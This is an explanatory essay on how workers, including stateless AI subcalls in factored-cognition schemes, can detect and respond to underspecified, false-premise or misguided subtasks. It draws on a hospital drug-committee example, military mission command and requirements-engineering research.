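# Pushback, Clarifying Questions and Escalation by Workers Handed Ill-Posed Subtasks

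## Ill-posed subtasks and the two kinds of worker who receive them

A subtask is a piece of a larger job that one worker hands to another. Managers hand subtasks to their staff, and general contractors hand them to electricians. Since about 2016, some AI researchers have also studied systems in which a person or a language model hands subtasks to many copies of the model. A subtask is underspecified if it leaves out information, so that several different results would fit the wording. It has a false premise if it is built on something untrue. It is misguided if it is clear and doable but doesn't serve the writer's purpose. An ill-posed subtask has at least one of these defects, and nobody can usefully do it as written. A worker who notices the problem can push back, ask what the writer meant, take the matter to someone else, or just do what the words say.

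### One committee, three bad subtasks

Suppose, as an invented example, that a hospital committee must decide whether to replace drug A with drug B on its children's ward. The chair divides the reading among three members of staff and sends each of them a single line:

1. Report whether B is cheaper.
2. Describe how the placebo group fared in the trial.
3. List B's common side effects in adults.

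The price request is underspecified, because "cheaper" could mean per dose, per course or per patient. Suppose a dose of A costs €3 and a dose of B costs €4. A full course takes 21 doses of A or 10 of B, so it costs €63 with A and €40 with B. Each patient on B also needs a €30 blood test, which brings B to €70 per patient. A is therefore cheaper per dose and per patient, but B is cheaper per course. Anyone who knows roughly how hospitals buy drugs can spot this without knowing anything about the committee, though they have to do the sums. If B were cheaper on all three measures, the ambiguity wouldn't matter and a plain "yes" would be fine.

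*Answering the Wrong Question* (2026), a paper on language models that answer when they ought to hold back, distinguishes questions that are underspecified because the context lacks a key detail from those that are underspecified because the asker's aim is unclear. A price list with no entry for B would be an example of the first kind. The committee's request is the second kind, because the worker has every number but doesn't know which one the committee wants. The paper's wider idea is that a model that answers a faulty question has answered a different question, with some details it made up. That seems right for people too. A pharmacist who reports "yes, B is cheaper" has answered "is B cheaper per course?", and the committee has no way of knowing that.

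The placebo request rests on a false premise. A placebo is a dummy treatment given to one group of patients for comparison, and this trial had none. Half the patients took A and half took B. Linguists call an assumption like "there was a placebo group" a presupposition. *CREPE* (2022), a study of questions with false presuppositions, describes a presupposition as something a speaker would normally expect everyone in the conversation to accept already. Because the speaker treats it as common knowledge, a reader can easily miss it. A question with a false presupposition has no direct answer, but a worker can easily produce something that looks like one. If the worker reports the patients on A under the chair's placebo heading, the committee will read that 60 in 100 recovered on placebo and 62 in 100 on B, and may well conclude that B does next to nothing.

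To catch this false premise, the worker needs the trial report and has to read the right part of it. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) wanted a language model to describe the placebo in reports of randomized trials. They split the job into two questions, "Did this RCT use a placebo?" and then "If so, what was it?" The first question tests the premise of the second. Their baseline program showed the model only the paragraph that looked most relevant, and it answered the yes-or-no question correctly for 71% of 48 trials. All 14 trials it got wrong did use a placebo, but the program had failed to pick out the passage that said so most clearly. When the researchers had the model consider every paragraph and combined the results, accuracy rose to 98%. Current models can read a whole paper at once, but even they can't find a placebo in a paragraph that doesn't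 mention it. A worker who sees too little of the report can therefore miss a false premise or wrongly reject a true one.

The side-effects request is different because the question itself is sound. A reference book lists B's common side effects in adults, and a careful worker can copy them out without error, but the list is of little use to a committee deciding about children. Only someone who knows what the list is for can object, and knowing more about drugs won't tell them that. Research on faulty questions mostly has no category for this. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gathered 20 datasets to test whether models know when not to answer. It names questions with unknown answers, underspecification, false premises, subjective interpretations and outdated information. *Answering the Wrong Question* has a similar list. Both sort questions by what is wrong with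 the question or its context, but a question can only be misguided relative to some larger job.

### What a worker can do

The worker who has one of these lines in hand has roughly seven options.

- Answer literally. "Yes, B is cheaper."
- State an assumption and proceed. "Taking the price of a full course, B is cheaper."
- Ask. "Do you want the price per dose, per course or per patient?" The worker then waits.
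- Correct the premise. "The trial had no placebo group. It compared B with A, and the patients on A fared as follows."
- Propose a better task. "You are deciding for the children's ward, so shall I list the side effects in children instead?"
- Refuse, with or without a reason, and hand the task back undone.
- Escalate, which means passing the problem to someone with more authority or information. Here that might be the hospital's chief pharmacist.

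Workers can combine these options, and often should. The pharmacist could give all three prices, say which one she would use, and ask whether the committee agrees. The options also differ in when they cause problems and for whom. A question takes an extra exchange right away, while a stated assumption causes almost no trouble if it is right, or if somebody reads it in time to object. The problems with a literal answer appear later, and usually affect someone other than the worker who gave it.

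Researchers who grade language models on this have to decide which of these responses count as noticing. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) includes instructions for an automatic grader, under which a reply to an underspecified question fails if it gives a single answer with no disclaimer and no challenge to the question. For questions with a false premise, the instructions use the example "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?" A reply passes if it flatly refuses, points out the mistake, or points out the mistake and then answers a corrected version. That standard is sensible for testing whether the model was fooled, but it is too low for the committee, because "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that" leaves the chair without placebo data and unaware that none ever existed.

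### The employee

A junior pharmacist who receives the side-effects request is well placed to notice the problem because she works in the building. She may have heard last week that the proposed change is for the children's ward, and if she hasn't, she can ask a colleague over lunch. If she received the price request instead, she might remember that this committee wanted course prices last time. She will also have to deal with the same chair next month, so catching a real problem could help her career, and asking a question the chair finds stupid could hurt it.

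*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on how people and AI agents hand work to each other, argues that a delegator passes on responsibility and some authority as well as dividing up a job. The paper borrows two ideas from the study of human organizations that bear on the pharmacist. One is the authority gradient, the difference in rank that makes a junior slow to contradict a senior. A senior person may write an underspecified request because they wrongly assume that the junior knows what the senior knows, and the junior may then keep quiet because of the same difference in rank.

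The other idea is the zone of indifference, the range of instructions that someone who has accepted an authority carries out without thinking hard about them. A request for a list of side effects falls well inside most pharmacists' zone. Tomašev and colleagues think AI agents also have such a zone, set by the developers' safety training and the system's standing instructions, and that a model complies with any request that doesn't trigger a hard rule. They worry most about chains of delegation, where a small misunderstanding can pass from A to B to C because each agent hands on the work without judging it. They propose building agents that can recognize a harmless but ambiguous request and then challenge whoever sent it or ask a human to check. This would be hard, because the agent has to pick out the ambiguous request from all the ordinary ones, and it may have much less information to judge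 by than the pharmacist does.

### The subcall

The other kind of worker comes from factored cognition, the idea of solving a hard problem by splitting it into small pieces, each handled by a worker who sees little else. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes to answer a question, and in that time you can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself, who are as capable and motivated as you are and also have 15 minutes each. You could do much more this way than alone. Ought calls this a one-step amplification. Each copy can then be given 100 copies of its own, and so on.

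Amplification in general means making a worker more capable by letting it pass subquestions to copies of itself. Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who proposed the scheme, gave an example in *capability amplification*, a post from 2016. A question-answering system can't say whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water, so a person with twenty seconds asks it three easier questions. The first is how to quantify solubility, and the system answers that you measure how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. The person then asks how much salt and how much sugar dissolve in a liter, gets 360 grams and 2 kilograms, and concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble. The two requests for amounts were well specified because the person had first settled how to measure solubility. The chair of the hospital committee skipped this step when using the word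 "cheaper."

Two years later, *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) described a version trained as a machine-learning system. It writes $H$ for the human, $X$ for the current model and $\operatorname{Amplify}^H(X)$ for the two working together. To answer a question $Q$, the human picks a subquestion $Q_1$ and the model returns $A_1 = X(Q_1)$. They repeat this $k$ times, and then the human composes the answer $A$. The model learns to produce $A$ from $Q$ directly, and the improved model serves as the helper in the next round. In the experiments, a hand-coded algorithm stood in for the human, and the tasks were puzzles such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The researchers note that this doesn't show whether people can split up messy real tasks. Even for these puzzles, they needed a way to return something other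 than an answer, so they added a special symbol, "?", which $H$ returns when the subanswers are inconsistent or inconclusive. Whoever receives it learns that something went wrong, but not what.

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is the idealized limit of the process. Paul Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018, first published in 2016) describes a man named Hugh who has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Rafael Harth, a commenter on the post, pointed out that this is a family of schemes with two settings, the human $h$ and the time $t$ that each copy gets to think. Another commenter asked how the process stops, since every copy is the same man and might just pass the question along. Vaniver, another reader, replied that it stops if each Hugh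 answers what he can and divides only what he can't, and added that a Hugh who is stuck could send back "I didn't know how to make progress on the subproblem you gave me."

When a commenter proposed one of these trees with ten levels, ten questions per person and a day of thought for each, Christiano guessed that it could get from no calculus to general relativity, though he admitted that most people are less optimistic. Such a tree contains over a billion subquestions. If one in a thousand were ill-posed, there would be about a million ill-posed subquestions.

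Each request in the tree is a subcall, sent by a parent to a child. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* shows one level of the tree in detail. The worker sees a workspace with three parts: a question, a body for notes and subquestions, and a reply. Suppose the question is "What is 351 × 5019?" The worker writes the subquestion "What is 300 × 5019?" in the body, and a separate worker receives it in a fresh workspace with the same three parts. The answer, 1,505,700, appears in the first worker's body. The worker gets 50 × 5019 = 250,950 in the same way, works out 1 × 5019 without help, adds the three numbers and finishes by sending the reply, 1,761,669. Each workspace can also have a budget of further calls, which the worker divides among the subquestions.

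The hospital's problem fits the same form. The parent's question is whether to replace A with B on the children's ward, and the parent's body contains the three requests. The worker who gets the third request sees only "List B's common side effects in adults." The word "children" appears only in the parent's workspace, which the worker can't see. These subcalls are stateless, so the worker remembers nothing between calls and knows only what the current message contains, plus the general knowledge any copy has. That general knowledge is enough to notice that "cheaper" is ambiguous. It is also enough for the placebo request if the message includes the trial report. But the worker can't tell from it what the side-effects list is for.

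In exchange, the subcall has none of the pharmacist's worries. It has no chair to impress and doesn't have to think about next month. Christiano and colleagues consider this an advantage over human teams, because the copies train only to solve the problem in front of them and nobody has to manage incentives, politics or conflicting preferences. In the basic scheme, the child also can't ask the parent a question and wait for an answer, so its one reply has to include everything it wants the parent to know. Richer forms of HCH allow follow-up messages. Ought describes the behavior it wants from a worker as "Return what is most helpful to the agent that instantiated you." On a fair reading, that permits a child to send back all three prices, or a note that the trial had no placebo group, instead of a literal answer.

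Commercial software now works in much this way. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tells developers that a subagent (a second copy of the model that the main one, its parent, can call) starts with no record of the parent's conversation unless it is a "fork." The parent passes it a single piece of text, and only the subagent's final message goes back. Anthropic therefore advises including any relevant file paths, error messages and decisions in that text. A subagent with the right file path could open the trial report and discover that nobody took a placebo, but it would learn about the children's ward only if the parent had mentioned it.

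## Sending the purpose with the task in military command

The worker who received "List B's common side effects in adults" could have objected only if the committee's aim had come with the request. Armies have the same problem, with worse consequences. A headquarters writes an order hours or days before anyone acts on it, and in that time the enemy may have moved or a bridge may have gone down. The officer carrying out the order can see this when the officer who wrote it can't. Many Western armies therefore send the purpose of an operation along with the tasks, so that a subordinate can change a task that no longer serves it. They call this approach mission command. The commander's intent is the short statement of purpose and desired end that the senior officer writes for subordinates.

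### From Prussia to the current US manual

The U.S. Army manual *Mission Command* (ADP 6-0, 2019) traces the approach to the reforms that followed Napoleon's defeat of Prussia at Jena in 1806, which it misdates to 1809. The reformers realized that commanders in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of that staff in 1857, thought that no plan could be relied on beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. He wanted commanders to issue only essential orders, which named the main objective and each unit's mission and left the tactical details to subordinates. He argued that a commander who keeps intervening takes over other people's work and ends up with more tasks than he can do. The German army wrote these ideas into its regulations in 1888 under the name *Auftragstaktik*, roughly "mission tactics."

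Moltke also saw that this freedom depends on subordinates knowing what an order is for. *Mission Command* (Stewart, 2009), an article by a Canadian defence scientist, quotes him as saying it is absolutely necessary that they recognize the object of the order, so that they can pursue it even when conditions force them to act differently than ordered. The article also retells the story of a Prussian major who made a tactical error by following his superior's direction. When the major protested that he had learned to treat a superior's order as if it came from the king, Prince Frederick Charles answered that the king had promoted him in the belief that he "would know when not to obey his orders."

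American officers drew on other sources too. *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command* (War on the Rocks, 2025) includes among them the Civil War and, after 1945, American generals' study of how outnumbered German forces had fought on the Eastern Front. The US Army's field regulations of 1905 already advised officers to stress the object and leave the means open when they couldn't foresee the circumstances. The term "commander's intent" entered American doctrine in 1982.

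In 2012 the U.S. Army replaced the term "command and control" with "mission command," which it used for a philosophy, a system and a staff function. General Stephen Townsend, quoted in the Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*, said that many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere." The July 2019 revision of the manual brought back "command and control" for the exercise of authority in general and kept "mission command" for the Army's approach to it, which is to let subordinates make decisions as far as the situation allows. The manual's seven principles are competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. A mission order states the result to achieve and leaves the method to the person who receives it.

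### What a statement of intent contains

Under the manual, a statement of intent should fit in a brief paragraph. It can include the purpose of the operation, the key tasks the force as a whole must perform, and the end state, meaning the conditions the commander wants to exist when the operation is over. The purpose should be broader than the reason given in the unit's own mission and explain how the operation fits into the higher commander's plan. Commanders write the statement themselves and, when they can, deliver it in person so subordinates can ask about specific points.

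A commander's intent must fit within the intent of the commander two levels up, and soldiers two levels down should understand and remember their commander's intent. The Marine Corps Association's *Commander's Intent Defined* has a similar rule that every Marine must know the intent two levels up.

An invented example shows why explaining the purpose only one level up may not be enough. A company has orders to hold a bridge. Its battalion wants the bridge so that a supply column can cross, and the brigade above wants the column in a certain town by dawn. If the enemy destroys the bridge, a company commander who knows only the order has nothing left to do. One who knows the battalion's purpose can look for a place where trucks can ford the river. One who also knows the brigade's purpose can tell whether using the ford would get the column to the town by dawn.

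Gary Klein, a researcher on decision-making, and his colleagues studied what American commanders actually wrote. In the early 1990s they examined 35 statements from brigade and battalion exercises at the US National Training Center. Klein derived seven components from them, which Stewart lists:

- the purpose of the mission, meaning the higher-level goals
- the objective, with a picture of the desired outcome
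- the sequence of the plan
- the reasons for the plan
- key decisions
- anti-goals, which are outcomes to avoid
- constraints and other considerations

Of the 35 statements, 34 described the desired outcome, but only eight gave any higher-level goals. More than a third of the text described the plan, which already appeared elsewhere in the order. The third hospital request also lacked higher-level goals.

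Klein suspected that the exercise was partly to blame, because nobody was playing the division or corps above the brigade. Stewart suggests instead that soldiers with little freedom in how they do a task have little use for its context. He compares Klein's count with two surveys. Australian army officers rated the purpose third in importance out of eight components and British personnel rated it fourth, but it ranked seventh by frequency in the American statements. Stewart points out that this compares what some officers said they valued with what others wrote during an exercise. British and Australian officers might also leave out the purpose when they have an order to finish.

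### What a subordinate may do when the order no longer fits

The U.S. Army manual uses "disciplined initiative" for the duty to act within the commander's intent when the order stops making sense. Subordinates follow the order until they realize that it no longer suits the situation. They then weigh whether acting differently would help enough to justify the risk of putting the wider operation out of step, and whether it would further the higher commander's intent. If there is time, they tell the commander what has changed and recommend a course of action. If they can't reach the commander, or the chance will pass before an answer comes, they must depart from the order and report when they can. If they can't decide whether to call or act, they should act, as long as they stay within the intent.

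The manual requires this as well as permitting it. It also encourages subordinates, in calmer moments, to report what they intend to do and then do it unless the commander says no. Of the hospital worker's options, this is closest to stating an assumption and proceeding, except that the commander has agreed in advance that silence means consent.

One of the manual's examples is the American parachute landing in Sicily in July 1943. Winds of up to 40 knots scattered 3,400 paratroopers far from their drop zones. Small groups cut communication lines, set up roadblocks and attacked whatever enemy positions they found, and some German reports put their strength at ten times the real number. The Army chose this case to illustrate its doctrine, so it is weak evidence of how often such initiative works.

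### The checks that run back up

A commander who has sent a statement of intent doesn't yet know what the subordinates made of it. A former battalion commander, who led an 850-soldier task force in Iraq in 2007, describes the remedy in Chief Executive's *I Don't Know What I've Said Until You Tell Me What You've Heard*. He treats commander's intent, the confirmation brief and the backbrief as three linked techniques. They run in this order:

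1. The commander gives the order and explains the intent.
2. Each subordinate immediately gives a confirmation brief, restating the intent, the unit's own task and how that task relates to what other units are doing. The commander corrects any misunderstanding on the spot.
3. The subordinates go away and work out how to do their tasks.
4. Each subordinate gives a backbrief, explaining the plan. The commander can now see whether it serves the intent and clashes with anyone else's plan, and the subordinate can raise problems that came up during planning.
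5. The subordinates carry out their plans, with any changes the commander has asked for.

The two briefs reveal different mistakes. Suppose the hospital worker with the price request gives a confirmation brief: "You want to know whether B is cheaper." The chair agrees, and neither notices that "cheaper" is ambiguous. In a backbrief, the worker would have to say, "I'll compare the price of a full course," and the chair could reply that the committee needs the cost per patient, including the blood test. A restatement shows that the worker received the message, but the worker can repeat an ambiguous word without deciding what it means. To plan the work, the worker has to choose a meaning, which the chair then hears in the backbrief.

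Generals used something like a backbrief long before the current manual. In a letter of April 4, 1864, Ulysses S. Grant told William T. Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army and damage the enemy's war resources. He left Sherman "free to execute it in your own way" but asked for his plan as early as possible. Sherman replied on April 10 with the plan and his understanding of its purpose. He wrote that he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or against Nathaniel Banks, another Union general.

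These exchanges also give subordinates a chance to ask questions. During one exercise at the National Training Center, a brigade commander wrote a long statement of intent that mostly told each unit what to do. When one of his battalion commanders asked him to clarify the battalion's mission, he answered with some frustration that if the battalion didn't get its part right, another task force wouldn't be able to get through. This answer was arguably a clearer statement of intent than the written one, and he gave it only because he was asked.

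### How often company commanders matched the intent

Shattuck and Woods (2000), in *Communication Of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems*, tested whether the purpose reaches subordinates. They gave the commanders of four active-duty US Army battalions an order from a fictional brigade. The battalion commanders and their staffs then wrote their own orders, including statements of intent. Each battalion's four company commanders wrote orders in turn and briefed them back to the battalion commander.

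The researchers then wrote two surprises for each battalion. In one, something blocked the company from completing its mission, but it could still achieve the battalion's larger objective. In the other, the company succeeded more easily than expected and had to decide what to do next. The researchers made sure the battalion's intent contained enough information to guide a response to both. Each battalion commander said how he expected his company commanders to react. The company commanders thought aloud on videotape as they decided, and their battalion commander watched the tapes to judge whether each decision matched his intent.

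Sixteen company commanders each faced two surprises, for a total of 32 decisions. The battalion commanders accepted 17 of these (53%) as matches. In three of the 17, the company commander had misread the information and picked the right action by luck. In three more, the battalion commander accepted a substantially different decision because the junior officer was "thinking along the right lines." Without those six, 11 of the 32 decisions (34%) matched.

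Company commanders who matched the intent generally began by working out where friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the order and its statement of intent, and recognized that they had to coordinate with neighboring units. Those who failed mostly didn't mention the intent at all. One planned a move that he didn't have time to complete. Some refused to act until they had more information, and others had the information but didn't use it. Some kept to their assigned mission even though an event nearby had put the larger objective at risk. A few disagreements arose because a battalion commander and a company commander understood a term such as "delay" differently. The company commanders had served under their battalion commanders for one week to 21 months, and those who had served longer didn't do noticeably better.

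Stewart doubts that the test measured the right thing. He says an army can use intent either to lead subordinates to the solution the commander has in mind or to set bounds within which any solution will do. The battalion commanders compared each decision with the one they had predicted, which suits the first use. Under the second, some of the 15 decisions that didn't match may have been acceptable. The three that were on "the right lines" probably were too, and counting them as matches would give 14 out of 32, or 44%.

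Even a generous reading of the results leaves many failures, although these officers had already briefed their orders back. A commander who hears a sound plan for the expected situation learns little about what the subordinate will do in an unexpected one. Shattuck and Woods suggest that commanders check whether subordinates understand the intent by posing hypothetical situations, for example by asking what the company would do if the enemy came from the other side. The study was small and had no comparison group working without statements of intent, so it can't show how much the statements helped.

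### Vague intent and shared training

One objection to relying on intent is that an unclear purpose is no better than an unclear task. A statement such as "defeat the enemy quickly while limiting losses" rules out almost nothing. Useful statements are hard to write, and the Marine Corps Association's *The Decline of the Mission/The Rise of Intent* attributes the many poor ones to the lack of a prescribed method. Commanders who try to be precise can also be too specific. Shattuck and Woods found that the method sections of intent statements were often so detailed that they amounted to a route, which is no help once something unforeseen blocks it.

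The other objection is that discretion works only if the people who receive the statement share the commander's unstated understanding. Stewart explains this with an idea from the Canadian researchers Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann, who compare intent to an iceberg. The explicit part, in the order, is the small visible tip. The hidden part is everything the commander leaves unsaid and expects subordinates to understand from their training, culture and experience. A general with long experience of multinational forces told British researchers that using mission command with people who don't understand it is likely to produce chaos, and that coalitions therefore tend to fall back on detailed orders.

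Giving units freedom can also weaken coordination. In Israel's Sinai campaign of 1956, Moshe Dayan gave brigades their targets and told them not to ask for more men or vehicles. At one point, one brigade watched while two others fought for an objective. Dayan later thought he had left the brigades too independent.

Changing a manual doesn't by itself produce the training and trust that mission command needs. War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, reports an analysis of 52 student research projects on mission command. The students named overly bureaucratic processes on home bases as one obstacle.

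The shared-training objection is weaker for a tree of subcalls than for a coalition. If the parent and child are copies of the same person or model, they are unlikely to disagree about what "delay" means.

### The side-effects request with its purpose attached

The committee chair could have written the third request like this:

> The hospital wants to cut spending on drugs without harming patients. The committee is deciding whether to replace drug A with drug B on the children's ward, and needs to know which side effects would rule B out there. List B's common side effects in adults.

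The first sentence gives the hospital's purpose, and the second gives the committee's, one level down. The last sentence hasn't changed. A worker who reads all three can see that a list for adults is a poor fit.

What the worker should do next depends on whether it can reach the person who assigned the task. The junior pharmacist has time to ask the chair, so under the Army's rule she should. A stateless subcall is more like an officer whose radio has failed, and should act within the intent and report the change. But the officer also has to consider whether acting alone would conflict with what others are doing. The chair may already have asked a colleague for the side effects in children and want the adult list for comparison. If the subcall sent only the children's list, the committee would then have two lists for children and none for adults. A safer reply would contain the adult list,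 a warning that it may not apply to children, and whatever the subcall can find about side effects in children.

The quality of the first message matters more for subcalls than for staff who can ask questions. The Marine Corps Association's *Simple Orders in Complex Warfare* likewise argues that commanders have a greater responsibility to make their intent clear when their units expect to lose communications.

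### What it costs to send the purpose every time

The two added sentences total 39 words, and the original request was seven. Reading them at normal speed takes about ten seconds, or 1% of the time available to one of Ought's fifteen-minute workers. It would take half the time of the person in Christiano's salt-and-sugar example, who had twenty seconds. In the ten-level tree with over a billion subquestions, adding two such sentences to each would add about 40 billion words.

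The length of the explanation also depends on how many levels of purpose each message includes. If each message carried the purpose of every level above it, at about 20 words a level, a request at the tenth level would include about 200 words of explanation. The Army's two-level rule would keep that to about 40, although a worker deep in the tree would then know nothing about the original question. Stating the purpose is easy when the parent can paste in its own question. Explaining how the subtask serves that question takes more thought. The chair, for example, has to work out that the committee wants the list in order to see what would rule B out.

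Sending the purpose has drawbacks besides making the message longer. A worker that knows the hospital wants to save money may play down B's side effects, or argue about the whole decision instead of listing them. A system that stores answers for reuse may also fail to recognize a repeated question when it arrives with a different purpose.

A parent could avoid most of this by explaining only the requests that need it. "What is 300 × 5019?" hardly needs explaining. But the chair sent the third request because the word "adults" looked fine, and so would have had no reason to explain that request.

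## Clarifying requirements before software is built

In software projects, drawing out what someone like the committee chair hasn't thought to say is a job in itself, called requirements engineering. It involves finding out what a system must do (its requirements), checking these requirements and writing them down so that developers build the right thing. Researchers in this field have measured how often requests go wrong and what it costs to fix them late, which helps in deciding when a worker should stop and ask.

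### From a request to a specification

Suppose the hospital asks a software firm for a screen that shows doctors "the cheaper drug" whenever they prescribe. A traditional project would run as follows:

1. An analyst interviews people at the hospital.
2. The analyst writes a specification, the document that lists the requirements.
3. The hospital and the firm review the specification.
4. Developers design the screen and write the code.
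5. Testers check the code, and then doctors try the screen themselves. Engineers call this last stage acceptance testing.

Many teams now repeat these steps every few weeks on a small part of the system instead of going through them once.

Much of the misunderstanding arises in the interview. According to *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023), most difficulties there are communication problems. The right people may be too busy to talk to the analyst. Experts leave out what they consider common sense and can't put some of their knowledge into words. Customers may describe a solution when the analyst needs to know the problem, and the two sides may use the same word differently. At the hospital, the pharmacist who knows that a child's dose depends on body weight might miss the interview, or attend and never mention it because everyone on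 the ward knows. The finance director might ask for a screen when his goal is a smaller drug bill.

Analysts also make mistakes. *LLMREI* (2025), a paper on automating these interviews with language models, warns that analysts can unconsciously favor information that fits what they already know. It also repeats a list of interview ambiguities from earlier work by Ferrari and colleagues, including incorrect disambiguation, in which the analyst settles on a meaning that the speaker didn't intend. For example, an analyst who last worked for a supermarket could easily take "cheaper" to mean the price per pack, without either person noticing. When an analyst does notice an ambiguous word, asking about it may bring out knowledge that the customer had never thought to mention.

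### Interviews, prototypes, acceptance tests and reviews

*Model-driven system development* (2011), a report on a pilot experiment, describes a participant who ran his own software business and dealt with ill-defined requirements all the time. Once he had learned enough from a customer, he began asking questions of the form "Is it correct that...?" to check his assumptions and to use the answers as an informal contract. His method works like the Army's backbrief, provided that the question contains a definite interpretation the customer can confirm or reject, as when a hospital is asked, "Is it correct that you mean the cost of a full course?"

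An interview can only reveal requirements the customer can put into words. A prototype, a rough working version of the software, gives the customer something to react to. Boehm and Basili (2001), in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, point out that the requirements of interactive systems often emerge from prototypes, and that projects shouldn't count every resulting change in requirements as an avoidable mistake. A doctor who sees the software recommend drug A to a patient halfway through a course of drug B will realize that the software must consider current treatment, which might never have occurred to her in an interview.

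Acceptance testing comes last, but a team can write the test cases before the code. One case, using the earlier prices, would be: "A costs €3 a dose for 21 doses. B costs €4 a dose for 10 doses, plus a €30 blood test. Which drug should the screen show?" The answer is A if the hospital wants the lowest total cost per patient, and B if it wants the lowest price for a course of the drug alone. Whoever fills in the expected result has to choose between these before anyone writes code.

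In a review, people other than the author read the specification and look for faults. Boehm and Basili report that peer reviews caught between 31% and 93% of defects across studies, with a median of about 60%. Reviews in which each reader had an assigned point of view caught 35% more defects than undirected reviews. These figures cover software defects in general, so the rate for misunderstood requirements may differ. A reviewer who has only the specification can spot a vague word, but needs outside knowledge to notice that something is missing. For the hospital's screen, a children's nurse might be more useful than a second analyst.

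Standards also ask for traceability, which *Req-Space* (2026), a study of tools for requirements review, describes as documenting how each requirement derives from a higher-level need and which parts of the system carry it out. This gives developers the purpose along with the task. A developer who wonders what "cheaper" means can trace the requirement back to "cut spending on drugs," which suggests it means cost per patient.

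### What companies report

The Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering project, or NaPiRE, surveys companies about how well these practices work. In a 2016 paper of the same name, Méndez Fernández, Wagner and colleagues analyzed complete answers from 228 companies in ten countries, mostly collected in 2014 and 2015. Each respondent read a list of 21 problems, picked the five most critical in their experience, and marked any that had been a major cause of project failure.

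| Problem | Companies that picked it | Of these, how many blamed it for a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete or hidden requirements | 109 (48%) | 43 (39%) |
| Communication flaws between team and customer | 93 (41%) | 45 (48%) |
| Moving targets (changing goals or requirements) | 76 (33%) | 39 (51%) |
| Underspecified requirements that are too abstract | 76 (33%) | 28 (37%) |

Incomplete or hidden requirements were among the three most cited problems for small, medium and large companies, whether they planned everything in advance or used agile methods, which deliver software in short cycles with frequent feedback. 60% of small agile companies cited them. When explaining the causes, 18% of the companies each named lack of time and inexperienced requirements staff, and 9% said the customer didn't know what he wanted. One respondent wrote, "Customer is busy and skips meetings."

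The survey records the opinions of people who build software, who may find it easier to blame the customer or the specification than their own code. The researchers also chose whom to invite, and about a third of the companies were Brazilian. Studies that used other methods had similar findings, though. In a 2018 survey by the Project Management Institute, which *Req-Space* summarizes, respondents could name up to three primary causes of project failure, and 35% named inaccurate requirements gathering. *Status Quo and Problems of Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (2023) asked people who build machine-learning systems to describe their problems in their own words. Many reported trouble understanding the business problem, or unclear goals and requirements.

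*Identifying relevant Factors of Requirements Quality* (2024), an industrial case study, used issue reports instead of opinions. Of 79 statements in these reports that linked a requirements problem to its effect on later work, 53 concerned a missing requirement and only 8 concerned ambiguity. Most of the missing requirements led to bugs or missing features. Issue reports include only problems that somebody noticed and traced back, so a misreading that nobody discovered wouldn't appear.

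Whether a requirement is ambiguous or missing affects what a worker should ask. A careful reader can notice an ambiguous word and ask about it, but if the requirements for hospital software omit that children's doses depend on weight, nothing on the page tells the developer. *The State-of-Practice in Requirements Elicitation* (2021) reports that interviews at 12 companies identified such tacit knowledge as a challenge, which none of the earlier studies it used for comparison had done. To find a missing requirement, a worker has to ask open questions such as "Who else will use this screen?" or have general knowledge about hospitals.

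### How much harm ambiguous wording does

Guides to writing specifications warn against many kinds of wording, including the passive voice and ambiguous pronouns, usually without evidence that such wording causes trouble later. The requirement "displays shall be provided" doesn't name who or what provides them. In "The unit stores the data, and it must meet the standard," "it" could be the unit or the data.

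*Applying Bayesian Data Analysis for Causal Inference about Requirements Quality* (Frattini, Fucci and colleagues, 2024) reports a controlled experiment on the effects of passive voice and ambiguous pronouns in requirements. The 25 participants, from industry and universities, read four requirements with different defects and drew a domain model for each. A domain model is a diagram of the things a system deals with and the links between them, which developers use to plan the code. Passive voice had only a minor effect on the diagrams. Ambiguous pronouns had a strong effect, most notably leading people to draw incorrect links.

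Earlier results on the passive voice were mixed. In an experiment by Femmer and colleagues, students who read passive sentences left more links out of their models, but no more actors or objects. When Krisch and a colleague asked domain experts to judge passive requirements, the experts found most of them unproblematic because the surrounding text supplied the missing information. For pronouns, Kamsties and colleagues found that students who translated requirements into a more formal notation misread 20% to 37% of the ambiguous ones. However, Frattini and colleagues note that the few studies of ambiguity in general found a negligible effect on later work.

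These findings may be compatible. In a real project, a developer who reads an ambiguous "it" has the rest of the document, some knowledge of the product and colleagues to ask, and any of these may settle the meaning. The experiment removed most of this context to isolate the effect of the sentence. A stateless subcall also receives little besides the sentence, so it may be closer to the laboratory setting than to a real project. But the experiment had only 25 participants and four requirements, so it is better evidence of which defects matter than of how often they cause errors.

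### Whether late fixes cost a hundred times more

Engineers who urge teams to clarify everything early often argue that mistakes cost more to fix the later they are found, an effect Barry Boehm first reported in 1976. His 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* drew on large systems at IBM, the telephone companies GTE and Bell Labs, and the defense contractor TRW. In one common summary of his figures, a requirements error that costs 1 unit to fix during requirements work costs 5 during design, 10 during coding and 50 during testing. On one of his curves for larger projects, the cost rose about a hundredfold before delivery. In 1988 Boehm and Philip Papaccio estimated that correcting a requirements error after release costs 50 to 200 times as much as correcting it early, as Steve McConnell recounts in *An Ounce of Prevention* (2001). The reasoning is plausible, since one sentence in a specification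 can determine hundreds of lines of code and dozens of tests.

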